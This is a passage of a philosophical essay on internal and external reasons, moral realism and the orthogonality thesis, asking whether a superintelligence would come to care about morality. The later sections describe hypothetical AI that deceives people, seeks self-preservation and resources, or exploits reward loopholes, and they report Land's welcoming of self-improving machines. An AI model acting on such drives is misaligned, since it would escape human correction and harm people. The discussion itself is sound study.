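3. What could explain it is Owen's coming to believe that family honour is a reason. But once he believes this he has a motive, and the internal interpretation fits him.
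4. Someone who defends external reasons must therefore say how Owen should come to believe it. Being swept away by his family's rhetoric is not enough. He has to get there by deliberating correctly, whatever his motives were before.
5. Deliberation has to start from some motive. If a sound route led from Owen's existing motives to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along, and if no route did, he could not have reasoned his way there.

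Williams thinks we can disapprove of a man who reasons well and call him cruel, selfish or imprudent. But if nothing in his motives would lead him to change, Williams calls it "bluff" to say he is also irrational. On this view, Street's coherent Caligula is cruel but has made no error of reasoning.

### Where critics find the argument weak

*The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay, 2009) surveys the standard readings of Williams and reports serious objections to all of them. On each reading, Williams argues that something is a reason for a person only if it can motivate them, and that it can motivate them only if something in their motivational set would make it motivating. External reasons by definition lack that connection, so he concludes that there are none. It is hard to find a meaning of "can" that makes both premises plausible.

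Suppose it means "would, if the person were ideally rational". Most philosophers agree that reasons would move an ideally rational person. But Williams then has to assume that becoming rational never requires a concern that one's present motives would not lead to, and his opponents deny this. They may say that Caligula is not fully rational because he lacks concern for other people. Korsgaard, the Kantian constructivist, objected in 1986 that doubts about whether reason can motivate us depend on a prior doubt about whether reason gives any guidance on what we should want.

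If "can" instead means "would, after sound deliberation from present motives", the first premise is no longer one that both sides accept. On the usual version of this reading, the argument also needs the Humean theory of motivation. Finlay notes that this theory is a causal claim, which presumably requires empirical evidence, and that nobody has confirmed it. Williams could avoid relying on the theory by letting the motivational set include any disposition to be moved. But then his view would rule out very little, because anyone whom pure reason could move would already have such a disposition.

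Williams said that his case rested chiefly on the link between reasons and explanation. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, argues that this link cannot support his case. Suppose a woman has no interest in counting blades of grass but would acquire one after radical brain surgery. She could then count the blades, and her new interest would explain why. If a reason only has to be capable of explaining an action in some possible situation, her supposed reason to count the blades meets that condition even before the surgery. To exclude it, Williams must require that the explanation involve sound deliberation from her present motives, which is the theory he was trying to establish.

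Finlay thinks Williams had a better argument, based on the meaning of the word "reason". On this reading, to believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. An external reason would then have to explain an action you would not take even if you deliberated soundly. This argument avoids the objections above but leaves the definition in dispute. Parfit would reject it because he thought reasons could not be defined.

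### Would fully rational agents converge?

Michael Smith accepted much of Williams's account of deliberation but hoped to derive a shared morality from it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he tied normative reasons to the desires people would have if those desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would be free of ignorance and error, and their desires would be coherent and unified. As Smith (2024) recalls in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, two people could meet all these conditions and still want very different things. He therefore added a convergence requirement, that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone whose desires had survived such criticism would desire it. On this view, if they would not converge on anything, nobody has any normative reasons.

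Smith was optimistic that reasoning would lead rational agents to the same values. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, he argued that moral debates have tended to end in agreement, and took this as evidence that they would continue to. But those debates were among humans, who began with similar desires, so their agreement is weak evidence about rational agents in general.

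Some preferences plainly will not converge. Sobel (1999), in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?*, explains how Smith deals with matters of taste. Smith prefers beer to wine, so a bar's very good wine is a reason for a wine drinker to go there but not for him. But he can agree that he would have the same reason if he preferred wine. If we count a person's tastes among their circumstances, Smith and the wine drinker can want the same thing for anyone in the same circumstances.

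Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For complete convergence, fully rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals, including personal ones. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about clothes, but they don't think others are irrational for dressing badly. Reflection would have to remove every ideal of this kind or show that reason requires everyone to hold it.

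Smith gave two arguments that reasons require convergence. The first was that without it, people who argue about reasons would be talking past each other, because each would mean "reason for me". Sobel replies that two people can disagree about a third person's reasons, because on the Humean view there is a fact about what that person would want after deliberating properly. Smith's second argument was that without convergence, our reasons would depend on whatever desires we happened to start with, which would be too arbitrary to give them any authority. Sobel answers that his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose chocolate, even though he could be perfectly rational without it. He sees nothing confused in the idea that all reasons are like this. Lenman similarly argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people can take their moral commitments seriously without expecting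 every rational agent to accept them.

Even if reasons did require convergence, it might not happen. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, points out that Smith gives all his agents the same facts and the same method of deliberation, so any difference in their final desires can only come from what they started with. They will converge only if the method can erase every initial difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), the philosopher Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but holds that people's final desires depend on their initial ones. Together, these views would mean that nobody has a reason to do anything. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on Values*, is also pessimistic about convergence and concludes that if there are normative reasons, we should doubt either Smith's account of them or his claim that they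 are the same for everyone.

Lillehammer also raises an objection to both Williams and Smith, who each need to say what makes deliberation sound. If the agent's desires decide this, any method the agent favours might count as sound, including the rule of acting only on false beliefs. Nobody could follow that rule, because picking out one's false beliefs requires true beliefs about one's beliefs. If the agent's desires do not decide it, some requirements on deliberation hold whatever the agent wants. Since deliberating is something people do, these requirements would be external reasons for action.

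He illustrates this with a man who lacks the imagination to grasp how his acts affect others. Only therapy, not deliberation, could give the man a better view. Smith can say that the man's reasons depend on what an improved version of him would advise. But to call that version improved, we need a standard that does not come from the man's present desires. Williams and Smith might answer that standards of good reasoning require much less than standards for what to want, since a rule against inconsistency does not require anyone to be kind. That seems right, but it means accepting that some norms bind agents who do not care about them.

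By 2024 Smith had decided that the route taken in *The Moral Problem* "leads to a dead end". He now starts from the nature of agents, who in his view have and use the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it. He argues that this alone subjects all reflective agents to moral requirements. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two principles from this account, which agents must weigh against each other. One resembles the principles of deontology, which judges acts by duties and not only by results, and the other resembles those of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

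### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Korsgaard defends an argument of this type, known as constitutivism because it appeals to what makes something an action or an agent. She starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a principle, which expresses a view of who they are, perhaps a parent, a doctor or a citizen. Korsgaard calls this view a practical identity. Someone who abandoned their principles whenever an impulse conflicted with them would have no unified self for their actions to belong to.

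In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard extended this to other people. On her account, a doctor's role gives the doctor reasons only because she values being a doctor, and as a reflective being she cannot act without some such identity. Treating her role as a source of reasons also commits her to valuing her own humanity, meaning her capacity to set ends for herself. Korsgaard argued that she must then value the same capacity in everyone. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that acting at all commits people to taking the means to their ends and to acting only on principles they could will as universal laws. If these arguments work, Caligula contradicts himself when he tortures someone. The step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's attracts much criticism, because Caligula might accept that his own humanity matters to him and deny that anyone else's has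 to.

*Agency, Shmagency* (Enoch 2006) raises an objection that would apply even if every step of Korsgaard's argument were right. Suppose that being an agent requires aiming at self-constitution, Korsgaard's term for making oneself into a unified person. Someone could reply that he doesn't mind whether he counts as an agent, and is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Philosophers often explain the point with chess. Anyone playing chess has to follow its rules, but if someone would rather play "shmess", which has different rules, neither the rules of chess nor being told that he isn't playing it gives him a reason to switch.

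Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A chess player can stop playing, but someone trying to give up agency would still be acting. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" involves looking for a reason and weighing it, as agents do. Enoch objects that being unable to drop an aim does not show that the aim has any authority. A man who could not stop playing chess might still wonder whether he had any reason to checkmate his opponent.

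Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, describes the core of the objection as the idea that constitutivists should worry about whether there is a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent. The best reply is that this question does not threaten constitutivism in the way Enoch expects. Silverstein (2015) argues in *The Shmagency Question* that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstand where agency's norms get their authority. People ask for reasons when they are deciding what to do, and constitutivists can hold that a reason just is whatever counts from that point of view. If so, they can use agency's own norms to answer a sceptic who wants a reason to be an agent. If he rejects every answer of that kind, it is unclear what he is asking for.

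This reply defends whatever norms agency involves, but it does not show that morality is among them. On a thin conception, an agent is anything that pursues goals and adjusts its means. Plausibly, no one who deliberates can avoid being an agent in this sense, but Caligula is one too, and that does not commit him to respecting his victims. If agency also requires respect for others, Caligula might admit that he is not an agent and carry on as before. Korsgaard needs a conception of agency that is inescapable and still rules him out. She argues that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's, but many philosophers remain unpersuaded.

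### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Moral realists think there are facts about value to discover, so they do not have to derive values from anyone's desires or from the nature of action. If they are right, agents might come to agree about these facts as astronomers agree about the distance to the moon. But realists must still explain how anyone discovers them.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have thought that kindness is a reason to harm the person who shows it, but creatures with that tendency would have left few descendants. Street thinks the influence was mostly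 indirect. Selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's apparent feeling that it should help another that has groomed it, and these shaped our reflective judgments. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have different considered views about infanticide.

Street asks realists how this history is related to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then evolution has pushed our judgments in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by chance. Likewise, most of our judgments about value would probably be false. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates such arguments with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are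 native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

Street argues that people can test a value judgment only against their other value judgments and the ordinary facts. So if evolution distorted the judgments we began with, a realist can't rely on centuries of moral reflection to have corrected them, because we have been checking distorted judgments against one another.

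If realists say instead that evolution's influence on our values is related to the truths about value, Street thinks they must claim that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise those truths. Parfit suggested that evolution might have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected giraffes for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and assesses it as a scientific hypothesis. Her alternative is that judging that they should care for their children led parents to do so, and they left more descendants as a result. On this account, the judgment helped because it linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, whether or not the judgment was true.

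Street argues that her explanation is better in three respects. It assumes less, because it does not need independent truths about value. It is clearer, because an animal that fails to notice a predator can be eaten, but nobody has said how failing to notice a truth about value would have harmed our ancestors. It also explains more. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, and many now think that doing so is wrong. A realist who agrees cannot explain the tendency by saying that our ancestors recognised a truth.

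### How realists answer

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. The account is easier to defend if facts about value are natural facts, because evolution could then have equipped us to notice them, as it equipped us to notice fires and cliffs. Street replies that we would still have to find out which natural facts are facts about value. To do so, she argues, we would rely on our judgments about particular cases, such as the judgment that Hitler was depraved, and evolution has influenced those judgments too.

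Other realists compare knowledge of value to astrophysics. Evolution did not select us for astrophysics, but it did select us for other abilities that make astrophysics possible. Street replies that grasping truths about value would take a specialised capacity, which is no more likely than the human eye to have appeared as an accidental by-product. This is one of her less convincing replies, since people might reason about value with the general intelligence they use for everything else. But general intelligence needs premises, and her argument about reflection applies to those.

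Another response is that Street's argument proves too much. Berker (2011), in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, describes the common complaint that it would also refute realism about reasons for belief. The claim that what we should believe depends on our attitudes is much harder to accept than the same claim about what we should do. If the comparison holds, Street must either extend her anti-realism to evidence, including the evidence for evolution, or explain why evidence is different.

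*Darwin and Moral Realism* (Skarsaune 2011) argues that realists can answer Street's evolutionary challenge whether or not it is true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If that claim is true, evolution has led us to many true beliefs without tracking value, because it made us enjoy certain things and also made us think enjoyment good. If it is false, much of what we believe about value is false, and realists should accept that sceptical conclusion. Street can object that realists have to assume something about value to show that we know about value. Realists can reply that we also rely on our eyes to check whether our eyesight is reliable. But intelligent social insects that cared only about the colony could defend their own values in the same way, starting from the claim that the colony's welfare is good, so the argument might reassure each side without bringing them to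 agree.

Pain is probably the hardest case for Street. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature having it is inclined to want it to stop. If the inclination isn't required, a patient could take a drug that made him enjoy the sensation and still be in pain, and it is hard to see why that pain would be bad for him. If it is required, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, as anti-realists say. But Parfit, who already grants that the dislike is necessary, could maintain that being in a state one dislikes is bad whatever anyone believes about it. On that understanding of realism, pain is still an independent reason for the person who suffers it. Showing that other people must care about it too takes a further argument.

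### Would knowing the facts settle what to do?

Timothy Williamson, in *Good as Usual* (2025), defends the view that the realists are right and that people know many facts about value. Clarke-Doane largely accepts this view in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), but argues that such knowledge would not settle what to do.

His argument builds on Street's example of two communities that use the word "good" for different natural properties. Street says that no standard independent of their attitudes could show that one community's use is better. Williamson answers that both may still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, as they would if they used one word for two different shapes. Clarke-Doane agrees but points out that the communities will still act differently.

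Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community could have used the word "ought" for a different property, which Clarke-Doane calls what we "ought-twin" to do, and suppose that we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane calls this a new open question, after G. E. Moore's argument that however fully we describe something in non-moral terms, we can still ask whether it is good.

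Clarke-Doane considers four answers. One is that people can know what they ought to do without feeling motivated to do it, so it is no surprise that they don't always act on what they know. He replies that this misses the point, because his question arises for someone who is still deliberating, however motivated they are.

Another suggestion is that "ought" may pick out a more natural property than "ought-twin", meaning one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities like different foods, and all the foods that one community calls "tasty" contain a certain chemical element. Its word marks the more natural category, but that doesn't give its members better taste in food. If "natural" is itself supposed to be partly normative, there will also be a "natural-twin", and the same question will arise again.

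A realist could also deny that twin properties exist. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to hold that few properties exist but normative ones do. He adds that even if normative properties had no twins, we could still ask whether to be guided by them. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can reach him, but perhaps not that rescuing him would be good.

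The most direct answer is that there is no gap, because knowing what one ought to do already settles what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that this depends on what "settles" means. If it refers to a factual relation between knowledge and decision, that relation will have a twin too. If it expresses a commitment to act, the commitment settles what to do, and the knowledge alone does not. A realist may protest that "ought" means whatever guides our decisions, so "ought-twin" is only one more fact about the world. But a member of the other community could say the same with the two words swapped.

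Clarke-Doane thinks that the only people who escape the problem are noncognitivists who hold that asking what one ought to do is just asking what to do. On their view, an agent settles the question by forming an intention. This explains how one agent can stop deliberating, but it gives two agents no reason to reach the same answer, because they could form opposite intentions without either having missed a fact.

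## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any terminal value. If two agents can know all the same facts and still form opposite intentions, a machine might know far more than any human and still want only paperclips. The thesis is about which agents could exist, but people who dispute it are often addressing a different question, for example which agents engineers are likely to build or whether a strange goal could be justified. A paperclip maximiser could be possible but very unlikely, and if someone did build one, it could still be wrong to want only paperclips.

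### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. He pictures intelligence and terminal values as the two axes of a graph, on which almost every point stands for a possible agent. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

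He allows a few exceptions besides the simple system that cannot hold a complicated goal. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

The Humean theory of motivation would dispose of one objection, that a very intelligent agent would form beliefs about what is good and that these would give it new motives. But Bostrom does not want to depend on that theory, and describes three ways in which his thesis could be true even if the theory is false:

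- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced.
- An agent could perhaps become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Engineers might be able to build an intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and make it pursue whatever goal they chose.

He even thinks the thesis is compatible with objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them. An agent might be superb at planning but lack some other faculty needed to grasp those facts. A moral realist can therefore accept the thesis and say the paperclip maximiser is intelligent but not fully rational.

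The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute, partly because it claims so little. Bostrom notes that it concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a particular goal. Accepting the thesis leaves open how likely a paperclip maximiser is.

### Being paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work out how to pursue, there is at least one possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in any way, because pursuing the goal is only as hard as working out how to achieve it.

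To support both forms, he imagines aliens who offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People could estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for better plans without special difficulty. They would also keep growing food, because they would need to eat to keep making paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions, and could answer them just as well without being paid.

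The orthogonality thesis does not cover impossible goals. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much it was paid. The thesis also does not imply that every agent design can be given every goal. Some theoretical designs can only pursue goals about their own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to make them care about diamonds in the outside world.

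The strong form may be false. Perhaps a mind could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that blind spot would make it worse at other things. The people in the story need no blind spot, because they know that paperclips are pointless and want the reward. The story therefore shows that planning for paperclips is feasible, but not that a mind without such a blind spot could keep them as its ultimate aim.

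Yudkowsky addresses that gap by describing what such a machine would think about. It calculates how many paperclips each action would produce and which action would produce the most. It evaluates changes to its own program the same way. These are all questions of fact. The machine never considers whether paperclips are worth making, so it does not need a blind spot to keep it from finding the answer.

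He also points to mathematical descriptions of idealised agents that can have any utility function. Some of these agents can reason about their own reasoning without losing their goals, although they would need an impossible amount of computing power. Anyone who thinks that all AI systems will come to value all sapient life must therefore explain why practical agents could have that goal but not the goal of making paperclips. Such an explanation may exist. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals would be stable in powerful, realistic machines, and that these might not include human-friendly goals.

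None of this implies that paperclips are as worthwhile as happiness. If we watched the machine improve itself, we would learn which programs lead to more paperclips, but nothing about what is good. Yudkowsky says the thesis conflicts only with the view that knowing what is right must motivate every mind that knows it.

### Could any argument persuade every mind?

Someone who holds that view might expect some moral argument to persuade every intelligent mind. In the essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky asks readers to consider every mind that a trillion bits could specify. There are about two to the power of a trillion such minds, and if even one of them is not persuaded, the argument is not universally compelling.

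Yudkowsky then describes how to build a mind that rejects an argument another mind accepts. Suppose that when the first mind accepts the argument, one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. This happens however good the argument is, because what a physical system does depends on how it is built. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

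He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable core inside every mind, a ghost that reads the program and can overrule it. But the program is the mind, and nothing else is inside to read it. He argues that a mind with every assumption removed would be something like a rock, not a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

The same is true of arguments about ordinary facts. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Under a standard rule, the chance that the next ball is red is 5/7. Another mind could start with different assumptions about the barrel, obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Few people would conclude that there is no fact about what the barrel contains. Likewise, a moral claim could be true even if some possible minds would never accept it.

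Counting possible minds does little to rule out a universal moral argument. Almost all prime numbers are odd, but that is no reason to doubt that 2 is even, and someone who thinks they have found such an argument already believes it is exceptional. The grey man is a stronger objection, but Kantians such as Korsgaard claim only that every agent is committed to Kantian principles, not that every mind will admit it. A mind that breaks down at the crucial moment is therefore not a counterexample to their claim.

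Some failures of reasoning also stop a mind from getting what it wants. A mind that wants to live and knows that a drink is poisonous, but concludes that it should drink it, will soon die. Perhaps every mind that can function in a complicated world has to accept a good deal of logic and evidence. For morality to be similar, minds that ignored it would have to be worse at getting what they want. Ignoring morality does not obviously make a paperclip maximiser worse at making paperclips.

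### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

The blogger Omnizoid, a moral realist, thinks that indifference to morality would be a surprising gap in a mind that was good at everything else. His argument has three steps:

1. Some things, such as pleasure, are objectively worth pursuing, and paperclips are not.
2. An agent with enough general intelligence would find this out.
3. A fully rational agent would then pursue what is worth pursuing.

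He gives moral realism a probability of about 85%. For the second step, he compares morality with mathematics. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that no bachelor can be married. Nobody learns such things just by looking, so he thinks it would be odd if the machine could discover them but not moral truths. Like some of the realists who answer Street, he thinks people can discover truths about value using the general ability to reason that evolution gave them, and he expects the same of a machine. One such truth, he thinks, is that it is irrational to be indifferent to future Tuesdays. He also uses this example to support the third step, since he thinks a fully rational person would not be indifferent to them.

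Omnizoid grants that we can imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. But he points out that we can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he denies, and we don't expect a very intelligent machine to be like that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has similar doubts about the usual story, in which the machine masters human moral philosophy to deceive people yet never applies what it has learned to its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious. Both writers mainly dispute how likely such a machine is. Omnizoid gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%, and still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

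Chappell agrees about future Tuesdays, but he does not think intelligence would be enough to remove the indifference. He compares the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning leads thinkers towards a centre near where they started, but the true centre looks no different from the others. A false view about what is possible may turn out to contradict itself, whereas false moral views often seem coherent. Omnizoid answers that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as tidy up old beliefs. But he would need to explain how a mind that started out caring only about paperclips could recognise a moral truth.

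Even if a machine learned what is right, it might not care. Dung makes this point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replying to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a machine that reasons better than humans should also be able to reconsider its goals. Dung accepts that it probably could, and that it might even write excellent ethics papers. But a machine that wants only paperclips will usually have no motive to change its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

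People change their goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody loses through reasoning, or that people and machines may differ in this respect.

His reply is less effective against the philosopher Peter Railton, whom he also discusses. Railton cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Responding to someone's needs arguably involves more than knowing about them. If Railton is right, machines that learned to be highly intelligent would tend to acquire some moral concern in the process, though he does not claim that they all must.

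The mathematician Olle Häggström describes a different route from moral knowledge to moral behaviour. It combines moral realism, the claim that people can know the moral facts, and moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all this is true, a superintelligence would know the moral facts and so be motivated to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, though he expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists.

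Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel the slightest urge to follow it. Strict internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is not really making moral judgments and is using moral words without fully meaning them. They would have to say the same of a machine that declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

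Dung thinks that to refute the orthogonality thesis, one must show that an agent needs particular goals in order to have, or to learn, certain abilities. Much current AI research seems to suggest that it doesn't. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward, and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. Within some limits (the reward must not be too rare, for example), engineers can train a system to become very good at pursuing almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games learned to score points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the much wider abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward.

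### Pearce and Yudkowsky on understanding pain

The philosopher David Pearce thinks no mind could fully understand conscious experience without caring about it. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that a paperclip maximiser that discovered what agony feels like from the inside would have to change its goals. On his view, anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood what it is. A machine that discovered intense pleasure might likewise give up all its paperclips to create more pleasure. Pearce does not deny that an unconscious machine could be a dangerous maximiser.

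Yudkowsky replied that the machine could know everything about pain that affects how many paperclips there will be. It could analyze a human brain, predict everything people in pain would do, including how they would try to escape it, and explain why philosophers write papers about how hard the feeling is to describe. It would still have no reason to build anything like human pleasure and pain into itself. He understands knowledge as the ability to narrow down which possible state of the world is the actual one, and by that measure the machine would lack no knowledge.

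He added that if understanding a motive requires sharing it, as Pearce held, then Pearce does not understand what it is to want paperclips above everything else. If he did, he would be making them. Pearce answered that the cases differ because we know that pain feels bad and pleasure feels good, but he saw no evidence that there could be an experience in which paperclips mattered in that way. He also objected to the idea that understanding is just prediction. Someone who could predict everything a bat does might still not know what it is like to navigate by echoes.

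Pearce may well be right about bats, but a machine could lack that kind of understanding and still be an excellent predictor and planner, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Pearce would have to show that a mind without the feeling is worse at predicting or planning. His best evidence is psychopaths, who he thinks are deluded because each sees himself as the centre of the universe. Yet a psychopath can be good at manipulating people whose feelings he doesn't share.

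The machine might also have to run simulations that felt pain to predict what people in pain would do. Even then, the suffering would change the machine's behaviour only if its design gave those simulations some control over what it did. Pearce's argument is better as a claim about justification. If agony is bad in itself, a machine that ignores it is ignoring something that matters, even if it never makes a false prediction.

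### Would a machine have to work out its own goal?

Dung's argument concerns a machine that already has a definite goal to protect. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a superintelligence would start out with one. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program in advance, because it leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Petersen concludes that a machine with a goal of any complexity must learn what that goal is.

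It is hard to see how anyone could learn a terminal value, because learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would seem to be the real terminal value. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which is too formal to be a goal itself. The machine would adjust its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they fitted together as well as they could. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

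Petersen then argues that this process would lead the machine towards ethics. Software can copy and modify itself, so the machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that carried on its work. It would want its descendants to continue its project, and it would see that it was itself continuing the project of its human designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. It would also find no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people. It would therefore look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this may simply be what ethical reasoning is.

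The last step is doubtful. Even without sharp lines, the machine could give less weight to goals less closely connected with its own. Parfit's donor is open to criticism because his concern stops abruptly at one mile, but someone whose concern faded gradually with distance would not be open to that criticism. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical, and admits that his argument does not cover goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy and shape. His estimate is compatible with Dung's claim, which is only about what is possible.

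### Land on intelligence as its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land also expects intelligence to shape an agent's goals, but not to make them kinder. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would seek things like self-preservation, efficiency and resources, because they help with nearly every goal. Land thinks these values, which most writers treat as instrumental, are the only terminal values that matter, and that any others found in nature are exaggerated instrumental ones. He considers intelligence the most important of them, and thinks a machine devoted to improving its own mind would outcompete one held back by an outside purpose, such as making paperclips or serving people.

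Yudkowsky replies to arguments like this that a paperclip maximiser's goal need not hold it back. If research would lead to more paperclips, the machine will do research, and it can do it well without loving knowledge. It could improve its own intelligence for the same reason. Land needs to show that having another goal would put a machine at a significant disadvantage, and that machines would face enough competition for that disadvantage to decide which of them survived. A government or a dominant machine might prevent such competition. Land's argument is therefore about what is likely under certain conditions, and does not rule out a superintelligence with some other aim.

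Land also thinks we should welcome this outcome. Yudkowsky had described a Gandhi who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Land replaces it with a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land says that if Gandhi refuses, he is ranking some fixed value above thought, and he cannot defend that ranking without relying on thought. But Gandhi can think carefully about the pill and conclude that it would put other people at risk. Using reason to protect something does not commit him to valuing reason more than the thing he protects. The victory of self-improving machines would not show that their goal was worth having either, just as the success of a virus does not show that the virus is good.

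### Values as a guide to what is relevant

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the problem of deciding what to think about and argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Animals evolved to notice what mattered to their survival, rather than first building a neutral picture of the world and then deciding what they wanted from it. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, so the taste is both a prediction and an evaluation.

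Heylighen thinks any intelligence would need values to filter the world in this way. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns, which gives around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more possibilities, so a machine that tried to judge every plan by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish. People cope because they have many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention and keep any one aim from taking over.

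Heylighen extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. He argues that because they learn by predicting human text, they pick up people's values along with their knowledge. If someone asks such a system to design a very productive paperclip factory, it will propose machines and materials but won't suggest using human flesh, because hardly anything in its training text would make that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

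That conclusion does not affect the weak form of the thesis, which only requires that some possible design could pursue the goal. The argument is more relevant to the strong form. If a mind needed many competing values to cope with the world, a single-minded maximiser would be less capable than other minds, and Yudkowsky would be wrong to say that its goal involves no extra difficulty.

But needing a filter does not determine which goal the filter serves. Chess programs never examine all 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. They estimate which positions are promising, and those estimates all serve the single aim of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which features of the world tend to matter for making paperclips. Like a person who wants to become rich, it would not have to list every possible obstacle.

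Whether language models acquire humanlike values also depends on how developers train them. Dung notes that developers of commercial models follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, which can reward behaviour that was uncommon in the original text. Heylighen himself describes systems that exploit loopholes in their reward, and says that language models need safeguards against harmful requests. Learning from human writing may make humanlike values more likely, but it does not guarantee them.

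### The obliqueness thesis

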